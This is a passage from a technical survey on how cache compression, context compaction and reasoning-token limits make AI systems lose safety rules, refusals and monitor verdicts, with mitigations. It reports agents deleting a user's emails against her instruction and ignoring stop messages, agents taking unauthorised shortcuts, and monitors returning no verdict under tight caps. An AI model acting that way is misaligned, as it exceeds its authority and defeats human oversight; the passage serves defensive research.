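Servers can also shrink the cache through quantization, which stores every entry less precisely. Pinning does not help here, because no entries are removed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 models and found no precision that was safe for all of them. With 4 bits per number, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. Gemma-2-9B was still safe at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2. Depending on the model, the remedy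 was to store the most sensitive layers at full precision, to scale small groups of numbers separately, or both. Storing some layers at full precision is a kind of reserve, though it protects precision instead of places in the cache.

### A limit on how often requests degrade

An operator could also decide how much harm from eviction is acceptable and then find the smallest cache that meets that limit. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, use this approach for ordinary tasks. They count a request as degraded if eviction lowers its score by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the full cache. At most 5% of requests may degrade. The procedure works as follows:

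1. Choose a list of cache sizes in advance, from 80% of the full cache down to 20%.
2. Run the same 1,200 sample requests with the full cache and with the largest size on the list.
3. Accept that size if no more than 47 requests degrade, then test the next smaller one.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last size accepted. If the first size fails, keep the full cache.

The cutoff is 47 rather than 60 (5% of 1,200) because a sample can have a lower rate of degraded requests than the traffic it represents. If the true rate were 5%, a sample would have less than a 5% chance of containing 47 or fewer degraded requests. The procedure therefore has at most a 5% chance of choosing a size that exceeds the 5% limit.

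For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of tasks, the procedure accepted a cache reduced to 75% of its full size with SnapKV and to 35% with a newer method, Layer-DefensiveKV. At 70%, SnapKV degraded 50 requests, or 4.2%, which was below the target but too close to it to pass. On a second set of tasks, SnapKV degraded 10.4% of requests even at 80%, so the procedure kept the full cache.

The guarantee covers the degradation rate across an equal mixture of the tested tasks, but not any single request or task. On the second set of tasks, Layer-DefensiveKV passed overall with 35% of the cache, but 29% of requests degraded in a task of finding common words. The guarantee also assumes that later requests resemble the sample. It compares results only with the full cache, so a request that already fails with the full cache cannot count as degraded.

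These limits matter more for safety, which Kang and colleagues did not test. If harmful requests made up 1% of traffic, eviction could remove every refusal and still stay within a 5% limit. An operator would need to test a separate sample of harmful requests and count lost refusals instead of lower task scores. By the same statistics, the operator would need 299 requests with no lost refusals to show with 95% confidence that eviction removes fewer than 1% of refusals, and about 3,000 to show that it removes fewer than 0.1%.

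Even a sample that large would represent only the kinds of harmful request it contained, and people who want a harmful answer can try other kinds.

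## Rules lost when an agent summarises its history

Cache eviction leaves the text of a rule in the conversation, so a server can recompute the deleted entries. Compaction replaces the text itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most agent software does this:

1. The software compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, usually 90 to 95% of the context window.
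2. When the context reaches the threshold, the software asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarise the work so far.
3. The software discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on from there. The next summary covers a history that begins with the previous one.

A rule that a user stated in the conversation therefore stays in force only if every summary repeats it.

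### The inbox of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her computer. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same procedure had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of the agent's history, which lost the instruction.

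That explanation is Yue's own. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that its reporters could not independently verify what happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Leftover instructions to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had earlier removed such instructions from the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had found them all. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, because those were new.

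Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and OpenClaw's summary prompt. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

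The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but not that it is correct.

### From a missing rule to a violation

In *Governance Decay*, Chen tested nine rules and seven models with the same sequence of events. The agent received a rule, did a long stretch of ordinary work, and was then asked to do something the rule prohibited. For example, a rule might forbid emails to anyone outside the company, and the user would later ask the agent to email an external lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's action broke the rule, for instance by addressing an email to an outside recipient.

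Chen ran 1,323 episodes across all conditions. No model broke the rule when it was in an uncompacted history. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. The rate after compaction was 0% for GLM-5.1, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

A language model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in 0% of episodes when the summary contained it and in 38% when it did not. Those figures include some sessions in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summary. In a smaller check of 81 compaction episodes, with three judges voting, the rates were 0% and 40%.

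Compaction increased violations most for rules that appeared only in the context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Summarising the context, like cache eviction, can't remove refusals that come from training.

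Chen worked alone, using synthetic tasks, deliberately short summaries and only 27 episodes for each model and condition. The user always ended by asking for the prohibited action, a request that many real sessions would never include. The effect also appeared with the summariser from LangMem, an existing memory library for building agents. With it, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM in 70%.

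*The Missing Boundary* provides independent evidence that agents can break rules because a summary omits them. It tested five models on simulated office and computing tasks in which an unauthorised shortcut was available, such as changing a live system before its owner had approved. Across ten kinds of task, agents took the shortcut in 62% of runs when a summary omitted the limits on their authority and in none when the limits stayed in the context, with the same tasks, tools and time pressure.

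For four of those tasks, the researchers also tested a summary that kept the limits. Agents stayed within the limits in every run, as they did with the full history. When the summary left the limits out, agents broke them in 87% of runs. The researchers omitted the limits on purpose, so these results show what happens when a rule is missing, but not how often real summaries omit one.

### The model that writes the summary

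The model that runs an agent usually writes its summaries too, so a high violation rate could come from a poor summary or from poor judgement afterwards. Chen separated the two by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the acting model broke an organisation's policy. The averages are calculated from the other figures.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts | Average |
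|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Average | 55% | 38% | 29% | |

GLM never broke the policy after compaction in the main experiment, but it did so in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Its apparent caution came largely from the summaries it wrote. This is a reason for a summariser to inherit the standard of care of the task that depends on it, as well as that task's priority.

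Chen slightly overstates the result in concluding that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. Changing the summariser moved the average by up to 51 points, but changing the agent also moved it by up to 26. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the policy about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Each combination had only 15 episodes, so the smaller differences could be chance.

### Competition for space in a summary

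A summary has room for only part of the history, so it may leave out a rule to fit in other information the agent might need. When Chen cut the maximum length of the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few operators would use a 15-word summary, so the results for 300 words, where 12% of summaries still left the rule out, are more relevant to real agents.

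Summaries also lose rules more often when the history is longer. Wang and colleagues put one instruction at the start of sessions of different lengths. In sessions where an agent used tools, the best open model kept the instruction in about 90% of summaries when the session was 10,000 tokens long, but in only 36% when it was 100,000 tokens long. The summaries hardly grew, so the longer sessions had to fit roughly ten times as much material into the same space.

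The instruction's position matters as well as space. When the researchers held the length at 100,000 tokens and moved the instruction nearer the end, most methods kept it more often. They suggest that an instruction is easier to retain if it is close to the request for a summary, which comes last. An early rule is therefore at a disadvantage in both space and position.

Explicitly asking for rules in the summary prompt helps less than one might expect. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences. In two of the three kinds of session that Wang and colleagues tested, it raised retention by an average of 14.5 percentage points compared with a general prompt from Anthropic, but in the third it lowered retention slightly. Marking an instruction as important also raised retention, but never above 40%. Across all the methods tested, summaries kept 17% of the inserted instructions.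 Many of those instructions were ordinary preferences about style or method, so the figure doesn't apply only to safety rules.

The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, along with the long agent sessions that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

*The Missing Boundary* suggests why prohibitions are so easy to lose. A progress report covers what the agent has done, what remains and what to do next. "Do not publish without approval" fits none of these categories, so a summary can omit it and still read as complete. This resembles starvation in scheduling, because text about the task takes the space the rule needs, but a summariser chooses what to keep by judgement and has no queue of requests.

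### Good scores and missing rules

Much of this evidence comes from small models or artificial histories. Salle and colleagues instead studied summaries that stronger agents wrote during long programming tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and behaviour. The task states three rules: don't copy the existing program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A judge model checked each summary for all three rules. Its labels closely matched a person's on 110 summaries, and most of its errors understated the losses.

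| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The summary prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. Losses accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one, and nothing restores a rule once it is lost. Chen found a similar increase in violations, which reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

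The ProgramBench losses later slowed. If every summary had dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, about 3% would have been left after ten, but 36% were left. A rule that gets into one summary may be more likely to get into the next. Claude Opus 4.6 also compacted its context less often than the two GPT models, so it probably contributed fewer of the later summaries, which may partly explain the higher retention.

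These losses were barely visible in task scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which reduced the average number of compactions in a GPT-5.4 run from 15 to two. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not change measurably. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction, most clearly in a test of reproducing research papers. Agents can reread their files to see what they have built, but the three rules existed only in the conversation.

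The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which contained 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 35.9% of those on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone, about six times the rate. An operator who judged a summariser by whether the agent finished its work would miss this difference.

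This study doesn't show that the missing rules led to cheating. The agents that broke the ProgramBench rules had started doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could instead have caused the omissions, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

### A reserve of 47 tokens

Pinning protects a rule from this competition. In Chen's version, the software stores the rules separately, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains them. Chen doesn't use scheduling terms, but the pinned text works like a reserved budget in the context window, because no other text can take its place.

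With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main experiment. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning did not make the agents too cautious. When Chen asked for actions that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents with the rule only in their full history. The methods that force extra attention onto an instruction had much greater drawbacks.

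A system prompt can serve as a reserve too, provided the software keeps it through every compaction. Chen put the same policies in four places and measured how much violations rose after compaction:

| Where the agent received the policy | Rise in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Stored memory | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

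This works for rules that an operator knows in advance, but Yue gave her instruction in the conversation, which the system prompt does not protect. OpenClaw has a setting, documented in *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, that restores chosen sections of an instruction file after compaction. By default, these include one called "Red Lines". The setting would preserve a rule that the user had written in that section, but not one typed into the chat.

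Keeping the oldest part of the history can also prevent violations. When Chen's software kept the beginning and end of the conversation, violations stayed at 0%, compared with 38% when it kept only the most recent part. The rule was at the beginning in these tests, so a rule that a user adds halfway through a session would need some other protection.

### Where pinning falls short

Software has to identify a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues used a separate small model for this, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message on its own and copies any lasting constraint into a list. The software then adds the list to every summary. This kept 90 to 95% of the inserted instructions, while summaries alone kept 1 to 12%, depending on the kind of session. In a test with two possible actions, the share of choices that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, little better than guessing,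 to between 93 and 96%.

Up to one in ten of the user's explicit instructions still went missing. The extractor doesn't read documents or tool outputs, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a company handbook. Chen's method also needs a rule that the software can quote, and some rules, such as not deleting the only backup, may never have been written down.

Rules also go out of date. "Don't delete anything until I confirm" should stop applying to a batch of emails once the user has confirmed, but a list that only grows would keep the rule unchanged. The agent might then refuse permitted work, or learn from the conversation that it can disregard pinned text. If a later message contradicts a pinned rule, the software has to determine which one applies. Chen recommends changing rules through a trusted channel outside the conversation, because a model can't reliably identify from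 text alone whether an update comes from the operator.

The size of the pinned set is a smaller problem for now. The real programming sessions that Salle and colleagues studied had about six constraints each, which would take up less than 300 tokens at 47 tokens per constraint. Chen also pinned the relevant policy among 15 others, and the agents never broke it. But an agent that worked for months and collected 200 rules of that length would need 9,400 tokens for them, almost all of a 10,000-token context, and would then need admission control.

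Finally, an agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The rest of the summary was unchanged, so in some sessions it may have described deletion as the agent's task. A pinned rule can conflict with a summary in the same way. In the first experiment of *The Missing Boundary*, agents exceeded their authority in 9% of runs in which the rules were intact and a shortcut was available, although none did so in the later experiment with ten other tasks. Rules can also lose influence in a long context without any compaction, and pinning doesn't prevent that.

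### Moving the rule into code

If a program outside the model checks each action against a rule, the rule holds even if the model forgets it. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to do this for multi-stage tasks. An orchestrator gives the agent the instructions and tools for one stage at a time. A validator looks for evidence that the agent has finished the stage, such as files on disk, and ignores the agent's report. A state file records the progress, and the agent can't alter the official record. If the evidence is incomplete, the orchestrator sends the agent back with a list of what is missing, and it stops the task after a set number of attempts.

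Only some rules can move into code. Huang and colleagues ask four questions about each one:

1. Can a program decide whether the agent has followed the rule? It can check an email address but not whether a message is tactful.
2. Does following the rule leave lasting evidence?
3. Does the rule matter beyond a single stage, so that there is a point at which to check it?
4. Would the check preserve the whole meaning of the sentence, so that the prompt no longer needs it?

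If any answer is no, the rule stays in the prompt.

They also compare the two kinds of rule mathematically. Suppose there are m rules, and each check in code fails with probability δ. If the failures are independent, the chance that all m rules hold is

(1 − δ)^m

For ten rules and a failure rate of 1%, this is 90%. The formula doesn't include the length of the context, whereas the chance that a model follows a written rule is assumed to fall as the context grows. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. It holds in practice only if the checks don't depend on anything the model has to remember.

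The experiment is much weaker evidence than the formula might suggest. It compared four ways of organising one long security audit, with a single set of results for each, and only StateGate led the agent through every stage to the correct finding. Another system with checks between stages relied partly on the agent's own reports. It produced 25,232 files for the agent to analyse, but the agent analysed only 19. With StateGate, the agent analysed all 178 files. A check in code is therefore only as reliable as the evidence it uses. The audit tested whether the agent completed required steps, so it provides little evidence about prohibitions.

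Shen and colleagues provide a closer comparison for safety rules. In their defence, STAR-Guard, a language model extracts each rule and records when it applies. One part puts the rule back into the current request when a related task arrives, and the other is their rule-based check on the agent's actions. They tested each part on Qwen3.5-4B, with long histories and a final request that did not repeat the rule:

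| Defence | Task completed safely | Task completed but rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Restoring the rule | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking actions in code | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Restoring the text removed most of the violations, and the check in code removed about half of those that restoration left. Combining them hardly reduced violations further, but the agent completed more tasks safely, perhaps because it proposed fewer actions that the check had to repair or block. With both, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in the experiment, while Llama 3.1 8B still broke some in 7.2% of runs. The check can enforce only the rules that the language model has extracted and matched to the task, so, like pinning, it is limited by the difficulty of recognising rules.

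The simplest way to enforce a rule is to withhold the tool needed to break it. In *The Missing Boundary*, agents without their rules did no harm when the software offered no unauthorised action, a result guaranteed by the setup. Yue's agent could have made suggestions with permission only to read emails, and the software could have added permission to delete when she pressed a button outside the chat. Withholding tools would not enforce a rule such as "delete only newsletters I no longer read", which depends on the model's judgement of each email.

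Most agents will therefore have some rules in code and others in the prompt, and Huang and colleagues multiply the success rates of the two groups to get the overall rate. Suppose eight rules are in code and each fails 0.1% of the time, while two are in the prompt and the model follows each 90% of the time. The chance that all ten hold is 0.999⁸ × 0.9², or about 80%, and nearly all of the risk comes from the two rules in the prompt.

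## How many reasoning tokens a safety decision needs

A rule in the prompt can prevent an action only if the model works out that the rule applies. Sometimes this is obvious, as when a user asks for something the rule names, but it can also take several steps. For example, before an agent deletes a folder of backups, it may have to find out whether the original files still exist. A reasoning model can take these steps in its reasoning tokens. To reserve tokens for them, an operator has to know how many the decision needs and whether that number has an upper limit.

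### Why longer inferences need more tokens

One pass through a 40-layer model performs many calculations in parallel, but only 40 layers' worth in sequence. A step that depends on another's result has to happen later in the stack. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains the value of written reasoning in these terms. When a model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can read it from the first layer onwards and use all 40 layers for the next step.

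*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that this limit holds for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, however it is trained. Each task has a ceiling, the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. If filler tokens or a restatement of the question replace the reasoning, accuracy falls to that ceiling. Accuracy can exceed the ceiling only if the tokens build on one another, so 200 extra tokens deepen a safety check only if they contain the check's reasoning.

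In an idealised setting, a transformer can need few reasoning tokens. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a transformer with two attention layers that answers a question made up of smaller questions, using about one token for each. Real models write whole sentences and use many more tokens.

These proofs concern what happens as problems grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that one well-known bound of this kind applies only to inputs far longer than any real context. The theory gives reason to expect that some safety decisions need reasoning tokens, but only experiments can show which decisions need them and how many they need.

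### Harm that the model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same 100 harmful requests. One version stated the request directly in the text. The other contained only scattered pieces, which the model had to combine to infer the request. A response counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful goal.

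Across 15 models, nearly all responses to the plainly stated requests were safe, even in long contexts. When the models had to infer the goal, 55% of responses were safe with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. GPT-OSS-20B found the intended goal in at least 95% of harmless counterparts built the same way, so the difficulty was not in combining the pieces.

The researchers then changed how much the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned. Models in this family have a setting called reasoning effort, which, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), adjusts the length budget for the reasoning. These are the shares of safe responses when the model had to infer the harm:

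| Reasoning effort | No surrounding text | 64,000 tokens of surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

Without surrounding text, nearly all the gain came from the first increase. In the long context, the second increase still added 23 points, and more than a third of responses remained unsafe.

Reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the extra tokens helped the model recognise harm. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, the model combined the pieces without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The average trace grew from 311 to 3,884 characters, or from roughly 80 to nearly 1,000 tokens at four characters per token.

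Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the goal and recognising it as harmful may compete for a limited number of reasoning tokens. That would be starvation, because the task would use up tokens that the safety decision needed. The results fit this idea but don't establish it, because higher effort gives the model more tokens for everything and may also change its style or how readily it consults its safety policy. A stricter test would fix the total number of tokens, vary how many solving the puzzle takes, and measure how often the model still recognises the harm.

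### Outcomes that are settled at the start

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, using thousands of harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they trained a probe on the activations at the first reasoning token, before the model had written any reasoning, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal.

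The probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen request that the model went on to refuse than to a randomly chosen one that it went on to answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A similar classifier that saw only the model's first word did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activations rather than the text.

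A predictable outcome isn't necessarily a fixed one. A weather forecast can be accurate in the morning without the afternoon's weather having already happened. Ri and colleagues therefore cut reasoning traces short at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If a fraction q of the answers were refusals, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

Disagreement is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, about the level of a 95-to-5 split, and it fell further as the traces grew.

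In 15 to 34% of traces, the reasoning appeared to switch at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer, usually because the outcome was already close to certain. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the switch, so real deliberation occurs but is rare.

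Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it did not improve any model's decisions on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three models complied more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. If the test had included only harmful requests, reasoning would have appeared to improve GPT-OSS-20B's judgement when it had only made the model more cautious.

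### Recognising and inferring

The two studies' results may differ because they used different tasks. When a request states the harm explicitly, one pass through the layers can be enough to detect it, so reasoning adds little and the decision would need almost no tokens. When the harm follows only from several pieces of text together, the model may have to combine them before it can detect the harm, which may take hundreds of tokens.

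The results of Yamaguchi and colleagues fall in between, because they followed decisions sentence by sentence only for requests whose outcome varied from trace to trace. Such requests may be a minority, and reasoning can affect their outcomes the most.

The gains at high effort on requests with inferred harm might come from the model refusing more of everything, as GPT-OSS-20B did when Ri and colleagues turned its reasoning on. The drop in unrecognised harm counts against this explanation, but Fu and colleagues describe their analysis of the traces as observational.

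An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model harmful requests, some with stated harm and some with harm that must be inferred, and pairing each with a similar harmless request. It would run them at several levels of reasoning effort and apply the probe throughout the reasoning. If the task makes the difference, the probe should do poorly at the first token when the harm must be inferred and improve as the model puts the information together. Extra tokens should then increase refusals of the harmful requests but not of the harmless ones. If refusals rise equally for both, the extra tokens have only made the model more cautious. The experiment could also replace the reasoning with filler of the same length, which should remove the benefit if the decision depends on a chain of steps.

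### What the tokens are about

More computation does not make a model safer if none of it concerns safety. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tested a defence called SafeThink on six reasoning models that accept images. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, the software rejects the step and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" before the model tries again. In one model, harmful compliance fell from 63.3% to 5.7%, and in another, on a different test, from 69.1% to 5.7%. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

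In these models, a few tokens that directed attention to safety did more than a much larger number without that direction. The phrase "Wait, think again" is an equally strong instruction to reconsider, but it did not bring the steps above the threshold. Letting the model write up to 20 versions of a step and keeping the safest did not either, whereas with the safety phrase two versions could be enough.

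Accuracy on a visual mathematics test hardly changed, going from 65.2% to 65.0%. But mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests, so the test can't measure whether the phrase makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ri and colleagues found that three related methods, which insert safety text into the reasoning, increased such refusals. One method cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%.

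The effect of reasoning also varies with model size. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), safer in the mid-sized models, and riskier again in the largest (235 billion). Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to a tendency to help at all costs, in which the model accepts a harmful aim as legitimate and then reasons competently towards it. The largest model differs from the others in more than size, so the reversal may not be a general effect of scale.

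They also conclude that risk tends to build up near the end of an unsafe trace. If so, reserving tokens for safety only at the beginning would leave the riskiest part uncovered. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on how well the overall trend of a trace matched the risk of the answer, but it agrees with the drop in the refusal score that Yin and colleagues measured at the final tokens of the reasoning.

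### A requested length is not a limit

A guarantee must cover the most tokens a safety decision can take, not just the usual number. The computation in a single pass is easy to predict, but the number of passes is not. A model stops only when it happens to sample an end marker, so a single predicted length can be far from the actual one, according to *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026).

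Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token. Its outputs average 100 tokens, but about one in a hundred is longer than 458 tokens. Because an output can be any length, no number of test runs can establish a worst case.

Predictions can still help an operator divide tokens sensibly among requests. The predictors in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* use a model's internal activations to estimate how much reasoning it needs to answer correctly, with the strongest signal in layers 12 to 17. Because they estimate only what the task needs, a request with an easy task and a well-hidden harm could get a small token allowance.

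Asking the model to be brief doesn't set a limit either. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on running such models, asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on school mathematics problems within a given number of tokens. These are the averages they used:

| Tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Used by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
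| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

When asked to use 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B exceeded that number on 82.5% of the problems. Both models tended towards the length the problems seemed to need, and accuracy hardly depended on the length requested. Verma advises enforcing the limit in software, by capping generated tokens or forcing the reasoning to end.

A hard cap has the role that a maximum number of repetitions has for a loop in a real-time program. If a check may write at most 500 tokens and the server produces at least 50 per second, writing takes at most

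500 / 50 = 10 seconds

The total time also includes reading the input and any delay from other work on the same hardware. The formula has to use the server's slowest possible speed, not its average. It can also be used to find how many tokens fit within a deadline. If an action can wait only two seconds, the check can use at most 100 tokens.

A token cap may cut the check off before it finishes. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens with its reasoning mode on, every response reached the cap, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy on mathematics problems was 8.4%. With the reasoning mode off and a cap of 1,024 tokens, the same model scored 93.2%, which shows that it could solve the problems.

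### Judges that never reach a verdict

The same thing can happen to a monitor. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the danger of 100 requests, replying with only a number from 0 to 1. Half of the requests were harmful.

With a cap of 16 tokens, all three models used every token on hidden reasoning and returned empty replies instead of ratings. With a cap of 500, two of them rated every request and the third rated 99. Every harmful request that got a rating scored higher than every harmless one. The models could judge the requests, but they needed more than 16 tokens to reason and then give a rating.

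Leong calls this token-budget starvation. It fits the definition of starvation more literally than most failures inside a network do, because the reasoning and the verdict draw on the same countable supply of tokens and the reasoning comes first. However, the competition is within the safety check, not between the check and the user's task.

A 16-token cap is realistic. The judges in *Style Over Substance* (2026) had one, which suits a model that answers immediately, while a reasoning classifier in the same study had a cap of 4,000. The danger arises when an operator replaces the first kind of judge with the second without raising the cap.

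Leong then varied the cap for o3 and fitted a curve to the share of requests that received a rating:

share with a rating = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T is the cap on reasoning tokens, T₅₀ is the cap at which half of the requests get a rating, and k sets how steeply that share rises with T. For simple harmless requests, T₅₀ was 46 tokens and k was 0.173. For adversarial harmful requests, T₅₀ was 117 tokens and k was 0.047. o3 needed a cap of about 59 tokens to rate 90% of the simple harmless requests and about 164 to rate 90% of the adversarial harmful ones.

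An operator who chose the cap by testing ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless, would therefore set it too low for harmful requests. According to the curve, a cap of 80 tokens is enough to rate more than 99% of the harmless requests but only 15% of the harmful ones. Leong measured this difference only in o3, with about 20 requests of each kind at each of the larger caps. The harmful requests were also longer and contained unusual text, so something other than harm may have made them slower to judge.

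### What a missing verdict should mean

Software needs a default for handling empty replies. Leong's program recorded them as 1.0, the most dangerous rating, which made 12 of 31 models appear to rate every request as dangerous in an early test with a 16-token cap. With a larger cap, most of these models no longer appeared to rate harmless requests as dangerous. A program that recorded empty replies as safe would have let every request through without an error message.

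The two defaults have very different costs. Suppose a monitor with o3's curves checks 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and every verdict it does reach is correct:

| Cap | Harmless actions with no verdict | Harmful actions with no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 59 tokens | about 950 | about 9 of 10 |
| 80 tokens | about 28 | 8 or 9 of 10 |
| 164 tokens | almost none | about 1 of 10 |

If a missing verdict counts as safe, the agent carries out every action in the last column. If it counts as unsafe, the monitor stops all ten harmful actions at any of these caps, but the harmless actions in the middle column become false alarms. The cap must still be large enough to keep those false alarms manageable. With a cap of 80 tokens, this default stops eight or nine harmful actions that would otherwise be carried out, and causes 28 needless interruptions a day. A cap of 59 tokens would cause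 about 950, enough that people might begin to approve actions without looking.

Some models omit verdicts for reasons other than running out of tokens, and then a larger cap doesn't help. In Leong's repeat test with at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini rated none of the ten harmful requests, so a missing rating could be treated as a warning. With GPT-5 nano, that rule would have blocked 19 of 20 harmless requests, because the model gave them no rating.

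A model can also fail as a safety judge by answering in the wrong format. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open models as judges of whether chatbots treat users in a psychologically safe way. Three of them gave verdicts that software could read in only 22%, 47% and 56% of cases. Three others nearly always replied in the right format but caught at most 2% of the safety failures, so a complete set of verdicts doesn't show that a judge is good at its task.

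Retrying failed calls can work. *TAF-MED* (2026) collected 12,000 verdicts from GPT-4o with none missing, using a 500-token cap, a fixed output format and up to eight attempts per verdict. The researchers were grading stored conversations, so they could wait. When a monitor holds up an action, eight attempts of ten seconds each take 80 seconds in the worst case, even if the first attempt nearly always succeeds. A faster fallback is one short attempt by a classifier that doesn't reason, with the action blocked if that fails too.

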